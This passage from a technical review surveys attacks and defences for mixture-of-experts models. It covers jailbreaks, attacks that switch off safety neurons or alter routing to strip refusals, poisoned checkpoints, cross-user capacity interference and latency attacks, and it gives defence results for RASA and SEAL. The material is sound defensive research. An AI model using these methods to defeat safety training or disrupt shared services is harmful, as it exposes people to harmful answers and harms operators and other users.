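The RASA models in the table were trained on all three jailbreak methods. Protection was much less reliable against methods left out of training. When Qwen3 was trained only on Persuasion, it responded harmlessly to 100% of Persuasion attacks, but to only 6% of DeepInception attacks and none of the FlipAttack attacks. OLMoE did better on new harmful requests that used the three methods it was trained on, responding harmlessly to between 87% and 99% of them.

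### What the RASA controls show

Liang and colleagues argue that ordinary safety training of the whole model teaches the routers to avoid unsafe experts but leaves those experts unsafe. To test this, they forced fully retrained OLMoE models to process each jailbreak with the original model's routing. The share of jailbreaks they handled harmlessly fell from nearly 100% to between 54% and 61%, but with RASA it stayed at 94% or more.

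This supports their explanation but does not prove it. In a fully retrained model, the experts have adapted to the new routing, so restoring the original routing could disrupt many abilities, including refusal. RASA barely changes the routing, so restoring the original is less likely to disrupt its models.

The test of the selected experts has a similar problem. Restoring these experts' old weights cut harmless responses from 100% to 31%, while restoring those of randomly chosen experts cut them only to 92%. But RASA had not retrained most of the experts, so most of the randomly chosen ones already had their old weights. Moving only the retrained experts into the original model is a more informative test, and it raised harmless responses from 10% to 74%.

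Training random experts to refuse also worked, sometimes better than RASA against unfamiliar attacks. After training only on FlipAttack, OLMoE responded harmlessly to 96% of DeepInception attempts with random experts, compared with 18% with the selected ones. However, over-refusal was 34% with random experts, compared with 12% with the selected ones, and it exceeded 80% when random experts were trained on the other two jailbreaks. Choosing the right experts therefore seems to matter more for limiting over-refusal than for making the model refuse attacks.

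Liang and colleagues also built an attack against RASA. It used full knowledge of the model to search for inputs that would get a harmful answer while avoiding the retrained experts. On OLMoE, the attack succeeded 12% of the time against the model trained with RASA, 60% against the fully retrained model, and 85% against the original. This is a stronger test than replaying old jailbreaks, but it covers only one attack on one small model.

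X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan an attack and adapt it over multiple turns, still succeeded against RASA 80% of the time. A version of RASA trained on such conversations reduced this to about half. RASA is a defence against hostile prompts, and Liang and colleagues did not test whether it still works if someone switches off neurons.

### Training the routers alone

Jiang and colleagues suggest training routers with safety in mind, or disabling dangerous routes, as promising defences. SafeMoE's results in the table are discouraging, but it is meant to preserve safety while a developer fine-tunes a model, so jailbreaks are not an entirely fair test of it.

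Liang and colleagues ran a more direct test by training only the routers and leaving the experts unchanged. OLMoE then responded harmlessly to 18% of FlipAttack attempts and 8% of DeepInception attempts, down from 47% and 10% for the original model. Training only the experts worked almost as well as the full method against the jailbreak used in training, but over-refusal increased in some cases. For OLMoE trained on FlipAttack, the over-refusal rate was 24% without router training and 12% with it. At least in this design, router training mainly limits side effects.

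### Strengthening the shared experts

Shared experts process every token, so an attacker cannot bypass them by changing the routing. Meng and colleagues therefore train only these experts to favour safe answers. Their method, SEAL, adds small matrices to the experts' weights. These matrices contain between 0.06% and 0.25% as many parameters as the model. After training, the operator can merge them into the weights, so they add no computation when the model runs.

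The training data consists of 41,251 harmful prompts and similar requests, each with a safer and a less safe answer. For each pair, direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, minimises

L = −ln σ(0.1 × (ln r_safe − ln r_unsafe))

Each r is the answer's probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the original model, and the function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start, both ratios are 1 and L is 0.69. If training doubles the safe answer's probability and halves the unsafe answer's, L falls to 0.63.

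The table shows the share of harmful requests that the models answered before and after SEAL. In the last column, the attacker has switched off safety-related neurons in the routed experts (those the router chooses).

| Model | Plain requests | Jailbreaks | After harmful fine-tuning | Neurons switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% | 86.9% → 74.3% | 39.4% → 14.8% |
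| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% | 94.1% → 86.5% | 74.2% → 13.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% | 77.8% → 48.9% | 48.0% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% | 53.2% → 47.1% | 5.9% → 13.2% |

(These rates are not comparable with GateBreaker's, because the two groups used different requests and judges. Unaltered DeepSeek-MoE answered 22.0% of harmful requests in one test and 61.3% in the other.)

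SEAL works well against plain requests, but all four models still answered 24% to 58% of jailbreaks. It offers little protection against an attacker who fine-tunes the model. SEAL lowered average scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning and maths by no more than 0.7 percentage points. Meng and colleagues do not report over-refusal, which these tests do not measure, so SEAL may have an unmeasured drawback like RASA's.

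A variant called SEAL++ discourages changes to neurons that already respond to harmful requests. It made almost no difference against jailbreaks. After harmful fine-tuning, it did better than SEAL on Qwen3.5 (33.8% of requests answered instead of 47.1%) but worse on GLM (58.5% instead of 48.9%).

The attacker in these tests adapts by choosing which experts to damage. On Qwen3.5, damage to the routed experts made the defended model less safe than the undefended one. Meng and colleagues suspect that its shared expert, about a tenth as wide as Qwen1.5's, is too small to make up for what the routed experts lose. When the attacker combined this damage with jailbreaks, SEAL also made GLM slightly less safe, raising the share of requests answered from 58.2% to 62.1%. Meng and colleagues did not test attackers who exploit how SEAL works. A test with an automated prompt attack was encouraging, as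 SEAL's rate stayed at 8% while the undefended model's rose from 28% to 40%, but it used only 50 requests.

Shared experts seem to be a good place to add safety training. Qwen1.5 answered 22.2% of plain harmful requests after training of its routed experts, but 13.1% after SEAL++ trained about the same number of parameters in its shared experts. Qwen1.5 may be a favourable case for this approach, because Wu and colleagues found that its shared experts contribute much more to refusals than its routed experts do. Yet SEAL's largest improvement on plain requests was in DeepSeek-MoE, where Wu and colleagues found the opposite. The method can apparently add refusals to shared experts even when they contributed little to refusals after the original training.

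Training both the shared and the routed experts made Qwen1.5 harder to attack by switching off neurons. When the attacker targeted both kinds of expert, the model answered 4.8% of plain harmful requests, compared with 16.6% when only the shared experts had been trained. In their abstract, Meng and colleagues attribute the 4.8% to combining SEAL with "router-level defenses", but this experiment trained routed experts, not routers. They leave tests with router defences to future work. The combined training was less effective against ordinary jailbreaks, where the model answered 61.8% of requests, compared with 56.5% when only the shared experts had been trained.

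Models without shared experts, such as Mixtral and GPT-OSS, cannot use SEAL at all.

### Is routing the cause?

Dense models can also easily stop refusing harmful requests. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing safety-related neurons from dense models greatly increased harmful answers, and other work in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakened their safety. This suggests another explanation for the MoE results. Safety training may create a fragile mechanism in any language model, and routing may merely help researchers find it.

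To tell these explanations apart, researchers could switch off the same share of neurons in a dense model and an MoE model with similar safety training, then compare how many refusals each loses. The GateBreaker, RASA and SEAL experiments include no dense model, so they cannot show that MoE models are more fragile than dense ones.

Some evidence about the routers favours the rival reading. *RASET* (2026) describes experiments that compare the routing when a model continues the same harmful prompt with a refusal and with a harmful answer. If the choice of experts caused the refusal, this difference should be about as large as the difference between two topics. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026) summarises the result as showing that routing mostly follows the topic. A model may therefore use much the same experts whether it explains how to make a weapon or refuses to.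 This also fits Wu and colleagues' finding that the same experts are active on harmful and harmless requests, and Liang and colleagues' finding that training the router alone failed.

Jiang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for a problem specific to MoE models. They turned refusals into harmful answers by changing only the routing, which dense models do not have. Even if routing does not normally determine whether a model refuses, sending tokens to the wrong experts can evidently stop it from refusing.

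Experts may not be the main source of refusals. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* cites Marbut and colleagues, who found that the internal signal for refusal did not match the pattern of expert use and concluded that attention plays a substantial part. It also notes that nobody had measured how much of this signal comes from the experts rather than from attention and other dense parts of the model. If much of it comes from attention, an attacker could weaken refusals by targeting attention, without altering the experts that RASA and SEAL retrain.

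## Defences and measurements compared across the attacks

The nine cases differ most in how much the attacker has to control and in how closely the experiments resemble a real service.

| Case | Run-time decision exploited | Attacker's access | Who bears the harm | Most realistic setting tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early exits | When the network stops | The victim's inputs, usually with the weights | Operator and waiting users | Network split between a small device and the cloud |
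| Dropped image tokens | Which patches stay | The victim's images and the weights | Operator, or owner of a battery-powered device | Energy and time on one GPU |
| Full expert buffers | Which tokens get an expert's places | Most of the batch, its order and the victim's output probabilities | Another user | Mixtral with an added capacity limit |
| Routing ties | Which tokens an expert picks | Most of the batch, its order and a copy of the weights | Another user | Two layers of Mixtral with a different router |
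| Repeated tokens | Which experts run, and so which GPUs | An ordinary account | Everyone in the batch | Commercial services |
| Hardware traces | Which experts run, or when the network stops | A program on the same machine, or timings of traffic | The user whose data the model processes | Early-exit network timed over the internet |
| Altered images | Which expert handles the image | The image and the weights | Whoever relies on the classification | Standard image collections |
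| Poisoned checkpoints | How the model responds to a trigger | Supplies the weights | Operator and users | Altered Mixtral in vLLM on four GPUs |
| Disabled safety neurons | Which parts of the model produce refusals | Control of the weights or the running model | Anyone whom a harmful answer could hurt | Complete open-weight models |

Only the repeated-token attack reached commercial services, while the two attacks on another user's answer or prompt required changes to how Mixtral assigns tokens to experts.

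### The conflict over expert capacity

Limiting how many tokens each expert accepts keeps any one GPU from falling far behind, but tokens from different users then compete for places, so one user can change another's answer. Removing the limit ends this competition, but repeated tokens can then overload a GPU and delay the whole batch.

A defence designed against only one of these attacks can make the other possible. Gu and colleagues, who survey attacks on speed and energy, suggest a router that caps the fraction of tokens sent to any single expert. If all users share this expert capacity limit, their tokens again compete for space, which is what Hayes and colleagues exploited.

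He and colleagues propose a limit called capacity-aware inference, which each GPU applies to the part of the batch that starts on it. Before sending tokens to experts on other GPUs, the GPU counts how many of its tokens chose each expert and drops those above C times the average. Users therefore compete only with others whose requests start on the same GPU.

Two of their refinements make the model faster or more accurate but give users new ways to affect each other. One lets extra experts on each token's own GPU process it if they have room. Whether they do depends on the other users, so an attacker might change a victim's output without taking a place in any expert originally chosen for the victim's tokens. The other refinement sets one combined limit for all the experts on a GPU. On a Qwen3 MoE model, the combined limit gave an average score of 74.8 and a speedup of 1.31 times, compared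 with 73.9 and 1.23 times for separate limits and a score of 75.6 with no limit. But under the combined limit, a token can lose its place because other users have overloaded a different expert on the same GPU.

In models that process images, He and colleagues drop image tokens before text tokens, since many image tokens are redundant. In a shared batch, users who send only text would then have priority over users who send photographs.

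Setting the limit separately for each request seems to resolve the conflict, at least for long prompts. In the earlier example of four experts and two requests of eight tokens, a shared limit with C = 1.25 gives each expert 10 places. A separate limit gives each request 5 places per expert. Each expert still receives at most 10 tokens, and neither request can take the other's places. The same holds for any number of requests, because the separate limits add up to the shared one, apart from rounding.

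A prompt of 16,384 identical tokens would lose most of its expert processing under such a limit. With Qwen3-30B-A3B and C = 2, each expert would accept 2,048 of the tokens and drop the other 14,336. The answer would probably be useless, but only the attacker would receive it.

This protection would reduce accuracy for honest users. In the small example, if one request sends seven tokens to expert 1 and the other sends two, the shared limit of 10 accommodates all nine, while separate limits drop two tokens from the first request. Requests that stay on one subject would lose the most, because they tend to use the same experts repeatedly. He and colleagues note that DeepSeek-V3's training also penalises severe imbalance within a single sequence, which should reduce this loss. Nobody appears to have measured a model's accuracy with separate limits.

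The limit is harder to apply to short requests. With Qwen3 and C = 2, a one-token request would get an eighth of a place in each expert, which the operator has to round up to one place so that the token can be processed. But a token never needs more than one place in an expert, so the limit has no effect, and a thousand such requests could all use the same expert. Decoding has the same problem because each request contributes one token at a time, though a concentrated load matters less there than in prefill. An attacker could try to exploit the rounding with many tiny prompts, but a system prompt or the markers added by chat software would make most of them long enough for the limit to work.

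Servers also often store their results for a shared system prompt and reuse them for other users. If the first user's request determined which of the prompt's tokens the experts dropped, that request would also affect the results reused for everyone else. The operator could avoid this by processing the shared prompt under a separate capacity limit.

Nguyen and colleagues divide an overloaded expert's tokens among several GPUs, which avoids the conflict without dropping any of them. This seems the better choice where the hardware allows it.

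### What each kind of defence guarantees

| Defence | What it guarantees | What it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch independence | Other users' inputs cannot change an answer | Delays, hardware traces and tampered weights | Slower computation and fewer routing methods |
| Work budget | A maximum amount of work in one part of the system | Overload elsewhere and worse answers above the limit | Accuracy or access for demanding users |
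| Randomisation | Nothing certain, though attacks take more attempts | Attackers who can try repeatedly | Accuracy or repeated runs |
| Monitoring | Nothing in advance | Attacks below the alarm threshold | False alarms and investigation |

Batch independence means that a request gets exactly the same answer whatever else is in the batch. It rules out any routing method in which different users' tokens compete. Even without such a method, answers can vary slightly because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds to 100 at each step. Adding the two small numbers first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

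GPU programs, called kernels, often group the terms of a sum differently when the batch size changes, which can slightly change the result. In an MoE model, this difference may change which of two closely ranked experts the router selects. Batch-invariant kernels use the same grouping for every batch size, so a request's results don't depend on the size of its batch. They usually run more slowly because they cannot switch to the fastest grouping for each batch.

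Batch-invariant kernels do not stop users from competing for an expert's places. They could even help an attacker who exploits routing ties, because exact ties could then occur without the rounding that Yona and colleagues had to add. An operator therefore needs independent routing as well as these kernels, although neither hides how long a batch takes.

A work budget limits how much work a request or group of requests can cause. Gu and colleagues prefer enforceable budgets to detection alone because a budget does not have to distinguish hostile inputs from difficult ones. An attacker cannot exceed the limit, but it also restricts honest users whose inputs are unusually demanding. Separate budgets for each part of a system also do not limit the total work, because an attacker can stay just below each one.

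The choice between individual and shared limits comes up again in GateDrain, a 2026 attack from Gu's own group that the survey describes. GateDrain targets a system in which a small model on a device passes images it is uncertain about to a larger model in the cloud, much like the split early-exit network in the DeepSloth experiment. Small changes to the images raised the share sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. Limiting each source and giving registered customers priority protected those customers, but an attacker with many identities could still flood the service. Adding a shared limit on all unregistered traffic cut the 99th-percentile delay for honest users from about 1.7 seconds to 85 milliseconds. However, the attacker's requests crowded out other unregistered users under that limit, and the share of honest unregistered requests that the cloud rejected rose from 2.8% to 52.1%.

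Randomisation makes an attack harder to plan but does not remove the attacker's influence. Suppose an expert has 38 places and drops the excess tokens at random. If an attacker sends it 84 tokens and a victim sends it 12, each of the victim's tokens gets a place with probability 38/96, or about 40%. The attacker can still lower this probability by sending more tokens, although changing the order of the batch no longer helps.

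He and colleagues found that random dropping lowered OLMoE's benchmark average from 64.0 to 61.3 at C = 2, 59.1 at C = 1.5 and 53.1 at C = 1. Keeping the tokens with the highest router scores instead gave an average of 61.1 at C = 1.

Monitoring leaves the model's answers unchanged and can detect attacks that nobody anticipated. Recording exit depths, counts of repeated tokens and the load on each GPU adds little overhead. These measurements are more useful for deciding where to investigate than for blocking requests automatically, because difficult images and long texts on one subject can look like attacks.

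### Where a work limit has to go

A limit can reduce heavy computation only if it applies before that computation starts. Gu and colleagues call a limit on what enters a stage an admission cap and a limit on what leaves it an emission cap. Their main example is an object detector, which proposes thousands of boxes around possible objects and then compares them to remove duplicates. Some attacks add thousands of false boxes to slow this comparison.

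An independent test of four such attacks lowered the detector's limit on reported boxes from 300 to 10. Under attack, the detector then reported 6 to 8 boxes instead of 152 to 300. It applied the limit after comparing the boxes, so the drop does not show that it did less work. The limit helps only whatever uses the boxes next. To reduce the work of comparing boxes, the operator has to limit how many enter the comparison.

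Yehezkel and colleagues tested a cap on the tokens in each block of a vision transformer. This is an admission cap, because the dropped tokens never reach the later computation. Capacity-aware inference also drops tokens before the GPUs exchange them and the experts run. Running the experts first and discarding the excess results afterwards would leave the overloaded GPU just as slow.

Limiting the number of tokens a language model can output also limits the decoding work, because each token takes another decoding step, but it does not change the prefill work for the prompt.

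### From a slow layer to a slow answer

Slowing one part of a model may have little effect on the time to first token (TTFT). Suppose a fraction f of the normal run time goes to the affected part, and an attack makes that part a times as slow. If everything else takes as long as before, the total time compared with normal is

total = 1 − f + fa

If one layer takes 3% of a request's run time and becomes four times as slow, the whole request takes 0.97 + 0.03 × 4 = 1.09 times as long, an increase of only 9%.

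Huang and colleagues' measurements on eight GPUs give an estimate of f for the expert computation, using the rearranged formula f = (total − 1) / (a − 1). When attack prompts filled the batch, Mixtral's expert computation took 2.68 times as long and its TTFT was 2.48 times normal, so f = 1.48 / 1.68, or about 0.88. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the figures were 1.89 and 1.22, so f = 0.22 / 0.89, or about 0.25.

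Each token uses about 360 million expert parameters in a Mixtral layer and about 40 million in a Qwen3 layer. Attention and other work therefore probably take up a larger share of Qwen3's time, which helps explain why the attack affects Mixtral more.

These estimates depend on the rest of the run time staying the same, and the same experiment casts doubt on that. When attack prompts made up half the batch, Mixtral's expert computation took 2.01 times as long and its TTFT was 1.61 times normal, which implies an f of only 0.60. With an f of 0.88, TTFT should have been 1.89 times normal. For Qwen3, the corresponding ratios of 1.42 and 1.12 imply an f of 0.29, close to the first estimate. For Llama-4-Scout, the ratios imply that the experts take all of the normal run time, which is impossible because attention takes time too.

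One likely reason is that the GPUs also exchange tokens unevenly, and Huang and colleagues timed only the expert computation. A study by He and colleagues found that limiting expert capacity shortened both the exchange and the computation. On 32 GPUs in four servers, Qwen3's figures imply an f of 0.52, twice the value on eight GPUs, perhaps because exchanging tokens between servers takes longer. The values of f are therefore rough estimates, and an operator should time every stage before relying on them.

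Whether a slowdown causes a missed deadline also depends on how much time is left. If D is the deadline and T the normal time, Gu and colleagues show that the attack misses the deadline only if

a > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f

Suppose a service normally takes 10 seconds to respond and has a limit of 20. By the full-attack estimates, it would miss that limit if Mixtral's experts took more than 2.1 times as long, which they did under the attack. Qwen3's experts would have to take about five times as long, far more than the measured 1.89.

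The formula leaves out queues, which can make a modest increase in work much more harmful, so a small value of f does not protect a service that has almost no spare capacity. GateDrain raised the demand on the cloud model by a factor of 2.16. On a server near its limit, the 99th-percentile delay for honest users rose by a factor of 2.26 to 12.8, depending on the arrival pattern of requests.

### Why the experiments are hard to compare

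*SoK* (Rathnasuriya, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveys research on networks that adapt their computation to the input. It groups attacks by whether they increase the computation per run, the number of steps, or the number of outputs that later parts of a system must process. Its accompanying material lists 34 attack papers and includes code for three representative attacks.

Rathnasuriya and colleagues define an efficiency attack as a search for a small change δ to an input x:

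maximise C(N, H, x + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

C is the amount of resources used to run network N on hardware H, and ε limits the size of the change. The formula describes DeepSloth and the attacks on vision transformers well, but it fits other cases less well. A user who writes a prompt of repeated tokens has no original input to stay close to, and a malicious publisher changes N instead of x. The formula also has no term for other users' requests, although they determine who waits and how long the queue becomes.

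Estimates of the share of run time taken by Qwen3's MoE layers differ between studies. He and colleagues report that capacity limits sped up one MoE layer of a Qwen3 model by a factor of 1.40 or 1.51, and the whole model by 1.23 or 1.31, respectively. These figures imply that MoE layers took 65 to 70% of the run time, much more than the 25% inferred from Huang and colleagues' test. He and colleagues timed the whole layer, including the exchange of tokens between GPUs, and used different hardware and batches, so neither percentage is a fixed property of Qwen3.

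Summaries can obscure such differences, as Gu and colleagues' survey does in some places. It gives the increase in Mixtral's latency under RepetitionCurse as 3.06 times, which is the lower end of a confidence interval from the test on commercial services. The average in that test was 4.9 times. DeSparsify removed 44 to 100% of the saving, but the survey presents these percentages as increases in computation. It also lists Misrouter as a latency attack, although that paper's abstract describes a way to bypass safety training. Readers should check the original papers before comparing the numbers in the survey's tables.

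As a baseline for measuring an attack, Gu and colleagues recommend harmless inputs of similar length, run on the same hardware and under the same load. They also recommend reporting the delay for other users, including the slowest 5% and 1% of requests. Huang and colleagues partly did this when they mixed harmless and hostile prompts on their own server. Users who shared a batch with an equal amount of attack text waited 1.61 times as long with Mixtral and 1.12 times as long with Qwen3. No such figures exist for the commercial services.

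Many defences look effective because the attacker does not adapt to them. For early-exit networks, DefQ adjusts JPEG compression to remove the patterns that DeepSloth adds to images. It restored the share of images that exited early to more than 85%, and its developers expected filters of this kind to withstand adaptive attacks. In the GateDrain experiments, however, adaptive attacks defeated all twelve filters tested, including JPEG compression and random resizing. The similar filter in *MOAT* needs the same test before anyone relies on it. Liang and colleagues, by contrast, built an attack against their own safety training.

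Most of the hardware tests were small. Zhang and colleagues measured the delay from their tampered router on four GPUs, and He and colleagues used eight. Huang and colleagues used up to 32 GPUs in four servers, as many as DeepSeek used for the prefill phase of DeepSeek-V3, but with much smaller models. None of these tests reproduces a busy service with changing traffic, several copies of the model and software that moves work between them.

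Independent replications are rare, and some have found only limited effects. Gu and colleagues cite a study that could not reproduce the original results for sponge examples and found an energy increase of at most about 3% on the image classifiers it tested. The independent test of attacks on object detectors covered 15 models and found that the attacks did not transfer between model versions or sizes. The evidence is stronger for attacks on vision transformers, since two groups separately removed nearly all of A-ViT's saving, though they altered the images in different ways.

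### Routers that choose between whole models

Some services use a router to choose between complete language models, sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. Shafran and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, found short token sequences that made such routers choose the expensive model when added to almost any question. The attack worked with and without access to the router's internals, and the added text did not noticeably worsen the answers. As with an early-exit network, the attacker makes an easy input look hard, but the extra cost can be larger because the expensive model may cost many times as much to run. The attacker may also want the better answer, so the operator can lose money even if no other user waits. A budget for the expensive model would limit that loss. As with expert capacity, though, if all customers share the budget, one can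 use it up and leave the others with the cheap model. Separate budgets prevent this unless the attacker can open many accounts.
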